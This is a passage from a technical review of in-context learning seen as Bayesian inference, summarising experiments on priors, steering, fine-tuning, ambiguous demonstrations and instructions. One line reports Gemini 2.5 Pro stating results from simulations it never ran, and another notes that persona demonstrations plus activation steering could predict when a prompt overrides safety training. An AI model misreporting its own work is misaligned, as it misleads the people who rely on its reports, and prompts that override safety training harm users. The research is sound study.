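Forgetting can also be Bayesian. A Bayesian predictor that expected the bias to change would give recent flips more weight, and in this experiment the bias did change. Text often changes subject too. The result counts against the particular mixture in which one task generates every demonstration independently. But a match between a model's behavior and some Bayesian formula becomes less informative as researchers get more freedom to choose the mixture and fit a new γ to each model. Gupta and colleagues say they don't claim the models themselves are Bayesian.

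They attribute most of the deviations to bad priors, not faulty updates. *BayesBench* (2026) weakens the case for that as a general rule. It showed models up to 100 coin flips, one per turn. Predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of small models often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models often moved much too close to 0 or 1. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian predictor that began with all biases equally probable gives heads a probability of 0.745. Only a prior that almost excluded moderate biases could justify a prediction of about 0.95.

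### Sudden shifts between hypotheses

Averaging over many prompts can make a model's change of task look gradual even when it is abrupt on each prompt. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave GPT-3.5 sequences of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. After a few flips, the model continued with sequences that looked random, but with more flips it switched sharply to repeating the pattern. When asked whether a sequence was random, it also moved abruptly from a confident yes to a confident no.

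Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as model selection, in which only the most probable hypothesis determines the output. They expect averaging over hypotheses to produce a gradual change, but it can be nearly as abrupt. Suppose the pattern has prior odds of 1 to 1,024 against a fair coin. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles those odds, because the pattern predicts it with certainty and a fair coin gives it a probability of one half. The pattern's posterior is 11% after seven such flips, 50% after ten and 89% after thirteen. A model that selects the most probable hypothesis would switch around the tenth flip, and one that averages would make most of the change within six flips. A steep curve is therefore evidence for inference over a few distinct hypotheses, but weak evidence about whether the model selects one or averages over them.

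A later model by partly the same researchers derives the S-shaped curve from a posterior. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that demonstrated a persona, such as a narcissist, by answering yes or no to questions about which statements one would make. They combined up to 128 demonstrations with activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal activations to make a behavior more or less likely. The vector is the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of texts. Their model has the form

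log odds of the persona = b + a × m + c × N^(1−α)

where N is the number of demonstrations, m is the strength of steering, and researchers fit the other quantities to the language model's behavior. The term b represents the prior odds, steering shifts them, and demonstrations add evidence. Converting log odds to a probability gives the S-shaped curve, and stronger steering towards the persona moves it to the left, so fewer demonstrations are needed for the switch.

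For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the formula's predictions at held-out steering strengths correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over five personas. The formula therefore describes behavior well, and it could help predict when a long prompt will override safety training. But under Bayes' rule, if demonstrations are independent given the task, evidence should grow in proportion to their number, N, so α should be zero. In the fitted curves, later demonstrations count for less than earlier ones. If α were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of demonstrations would only double the evidence.

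The steering results show that the effects of changing the activations and changing the prompt add up in log odds. This fits the idea that the network represents something like a degree of belief in the persona. It is less certain that the steering vector changes a prior, because a fixed amount of extra evidence would move the curve in the same way.

### Training on Bayesian answers

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), tested whether models can learn to update their beliefs better. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then saw which flight the user chose. The 624 possible users differed in how much they cared about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's preferences are the latent variable, and each choice is evidence about them.

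Untrained models mostly stopped improving after the first round. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51% by the last round, human participants from 39% to 47%, and a Bayesian program that initially treated all users as equally probable from 58% to 81%.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three open models in two ways. One set of training conversations contained the flights that users really chose, and the other contained the Bayesian program's recommendations, many of them wrong. The table gives accuracy after the first and the fifth round:

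| Model | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian recommendations than from users' true choices. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, training on true choices would also lead to the Bayesian predictor, because the choices are samples from a mixture over users and the three premises would apply. But Qiu and colleagues used only ten conversations per user, and a true choice in an early round depends on preferences the model cannot know yet. The Bayesian recommendation depends only on what the model has seen, so it is probably a less noisy signal. Training on Bayesian recommendations also helped the models with hotels and online shopping,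 for which they had seen no such recommendations.

A model might imitate Bayesian recommendations without using Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for the posterior inside the fine-tuned Gemma models. They trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a network's activations, to recover the probabilities that the Bayesian program gave to each preference. The probes recovered these probabilities from the middle layers onward in both fine-tuned models, more accurately in the one trained on Bayesian recommendations, but found no such signal in the original model.

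A probe may read information that does not affect the output, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the preference information inside the models. They mixed in activations typical of a particular preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, across eight layers and dozens of tokens. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the Bayesian program's would have changed and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations did this 77% of the time and the model trained on true choices 52%, where chance is 50%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. In the upper layers, the probes could still read the preferences, but changing them there no longer affected the recommendation.

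Next they used the preferences decoded by the probes to calculate the best flight exactly. For the model trained on Bayesian recommendations, the resulting choice matched the Bayesian program's 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own answers. For the other model the figures were 78% and 69%, so it encoded more information about the user than it used in its answers.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that a language model can represent something like a posterior and use it. The evidence is incomplete, because changing one layer at one token had no effect and the larger intervention often failed. It also comes from a model trained to imitate Bayes' rule. Ordinary pretraining and instruction tuning had not produced the same representation in the original model, at least for this task.

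### Working out the posterior in writing

In all these tests except some of Qiu and colleagues' follow-ups, the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared newer models with and without a reasoning mode. They first checked whether the probabilities a model states are consistent with one another. Someone who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 is inconsistent, and a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit by selling them a bet on each. When models stated related probabilities in separate chats, most were inconsistent in this way in more than half of cases. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

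The main test used an invented world with eight protein classes. The prompt gave the prior, the properties of each class and the accuracy of each of six experiments, and the model had to update its probabilities as results came in. Without reasoning, all five models diverged substantially from Bayes' rule within a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that also chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models calculated the posterior almost exactly, and Gemma 4 31B performed as well as the program throughout.

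In a harder version, the likelihoods had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this but reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

These results concern a different ability from the one Xie and colleagues tried to explain, because a few labeled sentences don't come with a prior, a list of tasks or likelihoods. The experiment closest to that setting is a game of 20 Questions in which the model proposed the possible animals and judged how well each answer fitted them. Filbry and colleagues compared the model's final probabilities with those implied by its judgements of the separate answers. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This tests whether a model combines its judgements properly, and a model could pass even if those judgements were wrong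 or the right animal was missing from its list.

### Whether the prior is the right one

A model that updates by Bayes' rule can still be wrong for a long time if it starts from a bad prior. Suppose its prior gives heads a probability of 0.7 and carries as much weight as ten earlier flips, seven of them heads. After three heads in ten flips it predicts 0.5, and after thirty heads in a hundred flips it predicts 0.34.

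In the experiments of Panwar and colleagues, the right prior was the training distribution, because the test tasks came from it. For a language model, the best prior would reflect how often people who write prompts mean each task. That may differ from how often the task appears in books and on websites, and a trained network's prior may not match the frequencies in its training data.

Users can't usually set this prior, because training has fixed it in the weights. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer to infer its prior from the prompt. The prompt contained 50 examples from each of 20 other tasks drawn from the same prior, followed by demonstrations of the actual task. When that prior was of a kind used in training, the network's predictions closely matched those of a Bayesian method that inferred the prior from the same examples.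 With priors outside the training range and few demonstrations, the network did better than this method. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because the network could extrapolate to new priors. However, few prompts contain a thousand examples from related tasks.

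## Which task a model chooses when demonstrations fit several

Most prompts contain only a few demonstrations, so when several tasks fit all of them, the model's choice depends on a prior it learned in training. Experimenters infer this prior from the model's behavior because nobody can read it directly from the weights. They write demonstrations that two rules fit equally well, then test the model on inputs where the rules disagree.

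Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, state the method formally. Take two rules, h₁ and h₂, that give each input a label of 0 or 1. Every demonstration (x, y) satisfies y = h₁(x) = h₂(x), and every query satisfies h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). The model's preference is then

accuracy on h₁ = number of queries answered with h₁(x) ÷ number of queries

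Each answer agrees with exactly one of the two rules, so a model's accuracy on h₂ is 100% minus its accuracy on h₁. A model with no preference scores 50% on both. So does a model that always answers 0, because Si and colleagues choose the queries so that each rule gives 0 on half of them. A score near 50% therefore doesn't distinguish a model that is undecided between the rules from one that has found neither.

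### AmbiBench

AmbiBench, the source of the sentences about ducks and researchers, has six tasks in three pairs. In the first pair, the rule depends on either the type of subject or the type of place. In the second, it depends on either whether the sentence mentions a religious leader or the gender of its pronoun ("He is in the museum with the rabbi"). In the third, it depends on whether the sentence contains a proper noun or whether it contains a negation ("Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio"). All the results below come from models released by 2022.

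In the first experiment, Tamkin and colleagues gave each model two demonstrations that fit both rules of a pair, followed by a query for which the rules gave different answers. They used 720 prompts with an instruction that named the category and 720 with the words "category withheld" in its place. They also hired people through the online platform Prolific. Each person answered only one prompt, with the same text the models received, so nobody could learn from one prompt to the next.

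Without the category, most models scored about 50%, as people did on most tasks. No one could do better on average, because the intended feature was chosen at random. Some models did worse because they often produced something other than X or Y. The perfect human score on negation comes from only about eight people, since 51 people took this version across six tasks. Eight people guessing at random would all be correct 0.4% of the time, and the chance of this happening in at least one of six tasks is about 2%. The preference for negation is therefore probably real, but the experiment gives only a rough idea of its strength.

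When the instruction named the category, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were trained on human feedback, came close. The original GPT-3 (davinci) did poorly, and so did smaller models trained on human feedback. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that a model needed both large size and human feedback to do well. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of the feedback-trained models or their training data.

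The second experiment withheld the category but provided up to twenty demonstrations. Models and 96 people, 16 for each feature, predicted each label before seeing it. Tamkin and colleagues compared both groups with a Bayesian oracle, a program that guesses until the examples separate the two rules and makes no mistakes afterwards. After k ≥ 1 examples, its expected accuracy is 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which is 75% after two examples and 97% after five. An ideal predictor would do better at first, because it also answers correctly whenever the two rules agree. Its accuracy is 1 − 0.5ᵏ⁺¹, or about 88% after two examples.

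All models fell well short of the oracle, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did better than the human participants. People did about as well as the GPT-3 model curie, which beat the much larger davinci. Training with human feedback lowered curie's accuracy and sharply raised davinci's. The weak models had no trouble with the format, since they always answered X or Y by the end of the twenty examples. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best models superhuman, because the human participants may have become tired or distracted.

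### Teaching a model to use ambiguous examples

OpenAI had trained its feedback models to follow instructions, so it was surprising that they were good at using examples to work out which rule applied. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the feedback data included some ambiguous instructions with examples that clarified them. To check this, they fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the remaining pair, repeating this for each pair.

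The fine-tuned models caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to surpass it over the first eight examples. In a control condition, only one feature varied within each prompt, so a prompt might include both animals and people but only indoor places. Fine-tuning on these prompts brought no improvement, although they had the same format and kinds of sentences.

A likely reason is that the wrong feature doesn't vary in the control prompts, so a model is never penalised for attending to it. In the ambiguous prompts, a model has to consider both features and drop one when a label contradicts it. This behaviour transferred to features absent from the fine-tuning data. But all six tasks use short template sentences and two letters, so the experiment doesn't show that it would transfer to less similar problems.

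Tamkin and colleagues also tested a more realistic case. An employee asks for commands that create storage on Amazon's servers and gives two examples, both of which put storage for someone with a Japanese name in Japan. When the next name is "Margaret Richards", the model can keep Japan as the location or choose one to match the name. In the tests, text-davinci-002 did both, and it moved the storage out of Japan far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding an example in which someone with a non-Japanese name also got storage in Japan almost eliminated these moves for other names of the same origin.

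The accuracy of more recent models still depends on which examples the prompt writer picks. For each of two tasks, Tong and colleagues wrote one set of ten demonstrations that fit several rules and another ten that pointed to a single rule. They tested models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher with the examples that pointed to a single rule and, as Bayes' rule predicts, this advantage generally grew as the prompt went from two examples to eight.

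### GPT-3 and the sentiment of reviews

In AmbiBench, neither rule in a pair is more natural than the other. Si and colleagues instead paired familiar tasks with incidental features of the same texts. In one prompt, all the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones about restaurants, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. Other prompts paired sentiment with a review's length, final punctuation mark, use of capitals or the presence of a word such as "food". Each prompt had 16 demonstrations with the labels 0 and 1, and the researchers scored the answers to 1,200 queries.

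Both davinci and text-davinci-002 generally followed sentiment. On toxic comments, neither model clearly favored toxicity or features such as the religion a comment mentioned. The models differed on tasks involving pairs of texts. For example, when the labels could show either whether one sentence implied another or where the text came from (a government document or fiction), davinci answered by source on 87.9% of queries and text-davinci-002 on only 28.7%. Training on instructions had apparently shifted the preference towards the tasks that researchers usually set with these datasets.

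Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the incidental feature. The table gives the average accuracy on that feature over all their datasets:

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature's values, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation in each demonstration | 61.2% | 64.3% |
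| Half the demonstrations separate the two features | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The last row is hard to explain by a prior alone. There, eight of the 16 demonstrations contradicted the default task. If 10% of labels are wrong, these eight should multiply the odds in favor of the incidental feature by 9⁸, or about 43 million. Yet text-davinci-002 followed that feature on only about half of the queries. It still mostly followed sentiment when the intended feature was something like punctuation.

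Part of the reason may be that the model had trouble detecting some features. Meaningful label words raised its use of the government-or-fiction distinction from 28.7% to 95.5%, so it could recognise the source of a text. The same change did not raise its use of word overlap between two sentences, which stayed below 40%. A measured preference for one rule can therefore reflect both how probable the rule is under the model's prior and how easily the model can apply it.

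### Why Bayes' rule favors simple rules

Punctuation is arguably a simpler feature than sentiment, so the models did not favor simplicity in any obvious sense. But a Bayesian predictor favors simple rules in one way, even if its prior gives simple and complex families of rules equal probability.

In one family of rules, the label depends only on whether the subject is an animal or a person. This family has two members, "X for animals" and "X for people". In a second family, the label can depend on both subject and place. Each of the four combinations (animal or person, indoors or outdoors) can have either label, so this family has 2⁴ = 16 members, including both simple rules. In this example, each family has a prior of 0.5, divided equally among its members, and the labels contain no errors.

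| Demonstrations so far | Share of the simple family that fits | Share of the complex family that fits | Odds for the simple family |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duck is in the canyon: X | 1/2 | 8/16 | 1 to 1 |
| The researcher is in the museum: Y | 1/2 | 4/16 | 2 to 1 |
| The duck is in the museum: X | 1/2 | 2/16 | 4 to 1 |

These shares are the families' marginal likelihoods, meaning the probability of the labels averaged over all the rules in a family. Both families contain a rule that fits perfectly, but the complex family has spread its probability over many label patterns that didn't occur. The simple family's advantage is called the Occam factor, after the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation. For "The researcher is in the meadow", the simple family gives Y, while one of the two complex rules that still fit gives Y and the other gives X. The probability of Y is therefore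 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the label were X, no simple rule would fit and the complex family would have all the probability.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, derive the same effect for Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends on a fixed number s of preceding ones. For a long sequence of T symbols from an alphabet of V,

log marginal likelihood ≈ log likelihood of the best-fitting chain − [Vˢ(V − 1) ÷ 2] × log T

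The subtracted term penalizes a chain for each probability that has to be estimated from the sequence. With three possible symbols and a sequence of 300 symbols, the penalty is about 17 for a chain in which each symbol depends on the previous one, and about 154 for a chain in which each depends on the previous three. If the sequence really does depend on the previous three symbols, the longer chain's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually outweighs its larger penalty, which grows only with log T.

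Transformers trained on both kinds of chain accordingly used pairs of neighboring symbols to predict a new sequence from a one-step chain, and groups of four for one from a three-step chain. In linear regression, they also favored a function that used half of the inputs over one that used all of them when both fitted the examples exactly.

The preference for simplicity disappeared when Deora and colleagues trained a transformer only on three-step chains. The transformer then used three-step statistics even for sequences from a one-step chain. In the example with ducks and researchers, this is like removing the simple family. The rule "X for animals" is still one of the 16 complex rules, but it is no more probable than any other rule that fits, so the probability of Y for the researcher in the meadow falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This preference came from the training data, as did the preference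 for low frequencies that Panwar and colleagues measured.

### Copying a bit or taking a majority

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven bits. The demonstrations fit both "copy the first bit" and "give the majority value of three particular bits", but the two rules gave different answers for the query. Across 50 prompts, GPT-4's answers matched the first bit.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the Occam factor. Suppose the candidates are all rules that copy one bit and all rules that take a majority of three, and the two families are equally probable. Strings of five bits allow five copying rules and ten majority rules, so a copying rule that fits is only twice as probable as a majority rule that fits. With seven bits, it is five times as probable. A stronger preference would have to come from the prior, and copying the first item in a list is common in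 text.

In a second set of prompts, the majority rule fitted the demonstrations and copying the first bit did not. GPT-4 then agreed more often with the majority rule, which Deora and colleagues take as evidence that it can use this more complex rule when necessary. Their prompts don't establish this, because a model could have scored perfectly by flipping the first bit. The researchers used only demonstrations and queries on which the two rules disagreed. With only two possible labels, every correct answer was therefore the opposite of the first bit.

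### Finding the simplest explanation

Choosing between two given rules is easier than finding the simplest explanation among many. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested the harder skill with invented worlds. Each world is a tree of made-up categories, such as "wumpus", with facts about their members and properties. They hid some of the facts, listed observations that follow from the hidden facts, and asked the model for hypotheses that explain the observations.

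If several rats and squirrels are all mammals, the single hypothesis "all rodents are mammals" explains every observation. "All rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together explain them too, but that takes two hypotheses. Sun and Saparov count an answer as weakly correct if it explains every observation and strongly correct if it matches the hidden facts. They also measure an answer's quality by dividing the average number of times each of its hypotheses is used to explain the observations by the same average for the hidden facts. In one example, three hidden facts are each used three times, for an average of 3, and a model's five hypotheses are used ten times in total, for an average of 2. The quality is then 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

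With one hidden fact and a tree of one level, all models had over 80% accuracy on both measures. With several hidden facts, accuracy for most models fell from above 80% to below 50% when the tree grew from one level to two. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, the newest closed model in the study, did much better than Llama 3 70B. On small trees, their answers often explained almost all the observations but were noticeably less often the simplest explanation, and this gap grew with the size of the tree. Common errors included reversing a relation ("all mammals are cats"), ignoring a category that would have covered several cases, and offering an observation as its own explanation.

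Eight worked examples helped when their trees were as large as the one in the question, but did little when their trees were small. Examples of matching size may show a model how to search the tree as well as what sort of answer to give. The Occam factor describes which explanation a predictor should favor among its candidates, but these models' candidates often seem not to include the best one.

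### Demonstrations that contradict one another

Sometimes no candidate task fits every demonstration, because one demonstration conflicts with the others. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks of this kind. The first used problems such as 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8 and 9 ? 4 = 13, where the question mark stands for an unknown operation. They changed one demonstration to follow another operation, as in 7 ? 2 = 5. The second task used invented words for colors and objects, with one wrong translation.

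A Bayesian predictor would choose the task that most demonstrations fit. If 10% of demonstrations contain an error, three examples of addition and one of subtraction favor addition by at least 81 to 1, and seven against one favor it by more than 500,000 to 1. But a single wrong demonstration among four to eight reduced the models' accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58. The loss persisted with eight demonstrations, and it occurred in the Qwen3 models even though they could reason in writing before answering.

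When the wrong demonstration turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer followed the minority operation in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Only three operations were possible, so a model choosing at random between the two wrong ones would have picked the minority operation 50% of the time. The models therefore followed the odd example to some extent, but the effect is weaker than it looks from the percentages alone.

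The damage also depended on where the wrong demonstration appeared in the prompt, another departure from Bayesian inference on independent examples. Jiao and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads in the early and middle layers that attend much more to some positions than to others. Heads in later layers reduced their support for the correct operation when a conflicting example was present. Disabling five to ten heads of either type improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, while disabling random heads made it worse. For Qwen3-4B, however, the improvement never exceeded 2%.

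Linear probes detected traces of both operations in the middle layers, so the models had not simply failed to encode the majority operation. The experiment used small models and doesn't show how larger ones handle such conflicts.

### Preferences of models and people

Whether a model's preference is good depends on what people who write such prompts usually mean. AmbiBench can't test this, because the intended feature was chosen at random. Si and colleagues used each dataset's standard task to stand in for what the writer meant, which is reasonable for film reviews. If 95 in 100 people who write an ambiguous prompt about reviews mean sentiment, a model that always chooses sentiment does as well as possible on average, but it fails the other five whenever the rules give different answers.

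Researchers have more data on which rules people find easy to learn. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models an experiment that psychologists had already run with people. A made-up word such as "wudsy" applies to some objects and not others, and the learner has to work out the rule from about 75 labeled examples. The objects differ in size, color and shape. Of the 112 rules, 34 concern only an object's own features ("blue or small"), and 78 also involve other objects ("the same shape as a yellow object").

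Over the last quarter of the examples, GPT-4 labeled 98.7% of objects correctly when the rules concerned an object's own features, compared with 93.2% for people. When the rules compared objects, GPT-4 labeled 73.7% correctly and people 79.2%. The much smaller Gemma 7B was closer to people on these rules, at 78.4%. From four experiments, Loo and colleagues conclude that language models fit human behavior at least as well as the best Bayesian programs, which build rules out of logical operations such as "and" and "not".

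GPT-4's stated rules were often more complicated than the true ones, because it tended to string together the features of objects it had seen. For "a circle or blue, but not both", it proposed circles that were large and green or medium and yellow, which matched 71% of the labels. Its final statement was equivalent to the true rule for 44.1% of the 34 simpler rules, compared with 82.4% for a Bayesian program. The statements matched 96.3% of GPT-4's own labels, so they probably described what it was doing fairly well. Nobody knows whether people would do better, because the original study found its participants' descriptions too vague to analyse.

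*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) reports that models sometimes favor jagged numerical functions, whereas people, according to earlier research, consistently favor smooth ones. The researchers gave Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 input-output pairs and asked for the next output. They then calculated how probable the models' predictions were under various assumptions about how smoothly the function varies. The predictions fitted jagged functions best when each input was a single number, and smooth functions best when it had three or four.

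Akata and colleagues point out that the measure can wrongly favour jagged functions. Under the assumption of a smooth function, the next value should fall within a narrow range, so even a small error makes a prediction look very improbable, while the assumption of a jagged function allows a wider range. Even the predictions of a program that did assume smooth functions scored higher under the jagged assumption. After a correction, some of the models' predictions fitted smoother functions better, though they still suggested functions that change over short distances. The contrast with people is therefore uncertain. Further training on smooth functions shifted the models' predictions toward them, so whatever preference the models have isn't fixed.

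The most direct comparison with people uses images. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined different objects in one picture and asked which of 16 options best described it. One picture might show a dog on the left and a car on the right, or one object with the name of another written across it. They put the same pictures to more than 54,000 people and to open models that accept both images and text. The table gives the share of answers that followed the first of each pair of cues:

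| Conflict | People | Gemma 4 12B | InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or written word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| Left or right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |
| Top or bottom | 50.5% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 62.3% |
| Coarse shapes or fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Foreground or background | 59.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.9% |

The models differ from people and from one another. Even within the Qwen3.5 family, models of different sizes chose the object over the written word anywhere from 29.4% to 96.5% of the time. A user who learns how one model resolves an ambiguous picture can't assume the next version will do the same.

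Gavrikov and colleagues also put five solved examples in the prompt, all labeled according to one cue, but the examples rarely had the intended effect. A smaller Gemma 4 model initially chose the top object 48.9% of the time. After five examples with the top object as the right answer, it did so only 4.6% of the time. When the prompt asked for the top object in words, the model chose it 99.9% of the time, so it could tell top from bottom.

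## Instructions as evidence about the task

If every demonstration shows either an animal outdoors or a person indoors, adding more of them can't reveal whether the labels depend on the subject or the place. A single instruction, such as "label by place", can distinguish the two rules. How much it shifts their probabilities depends on how likely it is to be about this task. Suppose the two rules start out equally probable, and there is a 10% chance that the instruction was meant for another task and carries no information about this one. The probability that the labels depend on place is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

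Nguyen and colleagues describe every instruction in this way. After reading it, the predictor has the prior

p × (prior if the instruction is about this task) + (1 − p) × (prior without the instruction)

They call p the instruction's reliability. The instruction's other property is specificity, or how little uncertainty about the task remains if the instruction is relevant. "Write this report as an accountant" leaves most of the task open, while a step-by-step workflow leaves very little open.

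### Lists of candidates and descriptions of the inputs

*In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (Lin, Bharti and Lee, 2025) studied one kind of instruction, a list of candidate rules at the start of the prompt. Each rule assigned 0 or 1 to each of a handful of possible inputs, and one rule on the list had produced the demonstrations. With three demonstrations, small transformers trained on such prompts predicted about 95% of labels correctly, compared with about 80% for transformers trained without the list.

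The list helps because it links the inputs to one another. If any table of labels is possible, one input's label gives no information about another's, so demonstrations help only when they include the query's input. One experiment used six inputs. Ten random demonstrations include the query's input 84% of the time, so copying its label when it appears and guessing otherwise gives 92% accuracy. Networks without the list reached about 90%, and networks with it reached about 99%, on rules that neither had seen in training. The advantage disappeared when the training data contained only eight different rules instead of 32, with both kinds of network reaching about 80%.

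Lin and colleagues also tested whether the networks could identify the right rule from the smallest set of examples that singled it out from the list. Accuracy was almost perfect on new lists of familiar rules and 80% to 90% on lists made up entirely of new rules. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that few real instructions list every candidate rule.

In *Task Descriptors Help Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Huang and Ge (2025) studied an instruction that contains no information about the rule. The task was a linear function, and the instruction gave only the average of the inputs, which was independent of the function's weights. Since the outputs had no noise, five demonstrations were enough to solve for five weights exactly, and a Bayes-optimal predictor would have ignored the instruction.

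A one-layer transformer with simplified attention benefits from the average because it can't solve the equations exactly. It predicts from a sum over the demonstrations that mixes the weights with the average of the inputs. That average differs from task to task, so fixed parameters can't correct for it. Huang and Ge prove that the network learns to subtract the average first, and that its error then goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. In their experiments, networks with one to three layers all had lower errors when the average accompanied each demonstration. When it appeared only once, at the start of the prompt, the one-layer network barely improved. An instruction can therefore help a limited network even when it contains no evidence about the task.

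### How many demonstrations an instruction is worth

Nguyen and colleagues use linear functions with noisy outputs to measure the evidence itself. A task consists of d weights, the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, and the noise has variance 1. Without an instruction, each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ₀². The instruction gives a value for each weight. If the instruction is relevant, the true weights lie around those values with variance τ², and the instruction's specificity is the precision c = 1 ÷ τ². If it is irrelevant, its values come from a random task unrelated to the true one.

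They then borrow a measure from Bayesian statistics called the effective sample size. If the predictor would need n* demonstrations without the instruction to match its error with the instruction and n demonstrations, the effective sample size is n* − n. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the output before noise is added.

In their main example, d is 5 and τ₀² is 10. With no instruction and no demonstrations, the best prediction is always 0, and the error is the sum of the five variances, or 50. A fully reliable instruction with a precision of 100 reduces each variance to 0.01 and the error to 0.05. When little is known about the weights beforehand, the error after t demonstrations is about

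d ÷ (t − d − 1) = 5 ÷ (t − 6)

which equals 0.05 when t is 106. The instruction is worth about 106 demonstrations.

The general formula is c + d + 1. The c term arises because each demonstration adds an average of 1 to the precision of every weight, so matching a precision of 100 takes 100 demonstrations. The other d + 1 demonstrations are needed because random inputs cover some combinations of weights poorly. The first 100 demonstrations make up for much of this poor coverage, so after them the same instruction is equivalent to 103 more.

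### The cap on an instruction that may be irrelevant

If the instruction is relevant only 90% of the time, its initial value falls from 106 demonstrations to 4.7. Before any demonstrations, nothing in the prompt shows whether it is relevant. The best predictor therefore hedges by multiplying each suggested weight m by p. To find its error, note that instructions don't change how common each task is overall, so the suggested weights must have a variance of τ₀² − τ². The expected squared error per weight is then

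- (1 − p)² × (τ₀² − τ²) + τ² if the instruction is relevant, and
- τ₀² + p² × (τ₀² − τ²) if it is irrelevant.

Weighting these by p and 1 − p and adding up over the d weights gives

error = d × [(1 − p²) × τ₀² + p² × τ²]

A more specific instruction has a smaller τ², which reduces only the second term, so the error cannot fall below the first. With p = 0.9, the first term is 5 × 0.19 × 10 = 9.5, of which irrelevant instructions contribute 9.05. When the instruction is irrelevant, the predictor's error is 90.5, compared with 50 if it had no instruction.

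Demonstrations alone soon bring the error below this floor of 9.5. Four are not quite enough, because they leave one of five directions completely undetermined, and that direction alone contributes an error of 10. Interpolating between four and five demonstrations puts the error at 9.5 after about 4.7, so an instruction with 90% reliability can be worth at most about 4.7 demonstrations at the start. Raising the precision from 1 to 100 multiplies the value of a reliable instruction by about 18, but raises the value of a 90% reliable one only from 4.1 to 4.7.

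Even a small risk that an instruction is irrelevant sharply reduces its value. In the same setting, an instruction with a precision of 10 is as useful as 15.9 demonstrations if it is certainly relevant, 9.0 at 99% reliability and 4.7 at 90%. The cap on an instruction's value rises with the number of weights, to about 41 demonstrations for 50 weights at 90% reliability, because there are more weights to learn from demonstrations. The exact numbers depend on the normal distributions, but some cap exists for priors of any shape. Under squared error, at least a share 1 − p of the original error always remains at reliability p, for inputs of the kind used here.

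### What demonstrations add to an instruction

Demonstrations can show whether an instruction is relevant. For a typical input, the output is within about 1 of what a precise, relevant instruction predicts, and the difference is mostly noise. The prediction from an irrelevant instruction is typically off by about 10. A few demonstrations therefore usually change the odds of relevance greatly, but the instruction's value recovers more slowly, because learning that an instruction is wrong doesn't identify the right task. The value is 4.6 after three demonstrations, 6.7 after five, 18.5 after eight and 83.5 after a hundred. Until there are enough demonstrations to determine all five weights, cases with a wrong instruction account for most of the average error.

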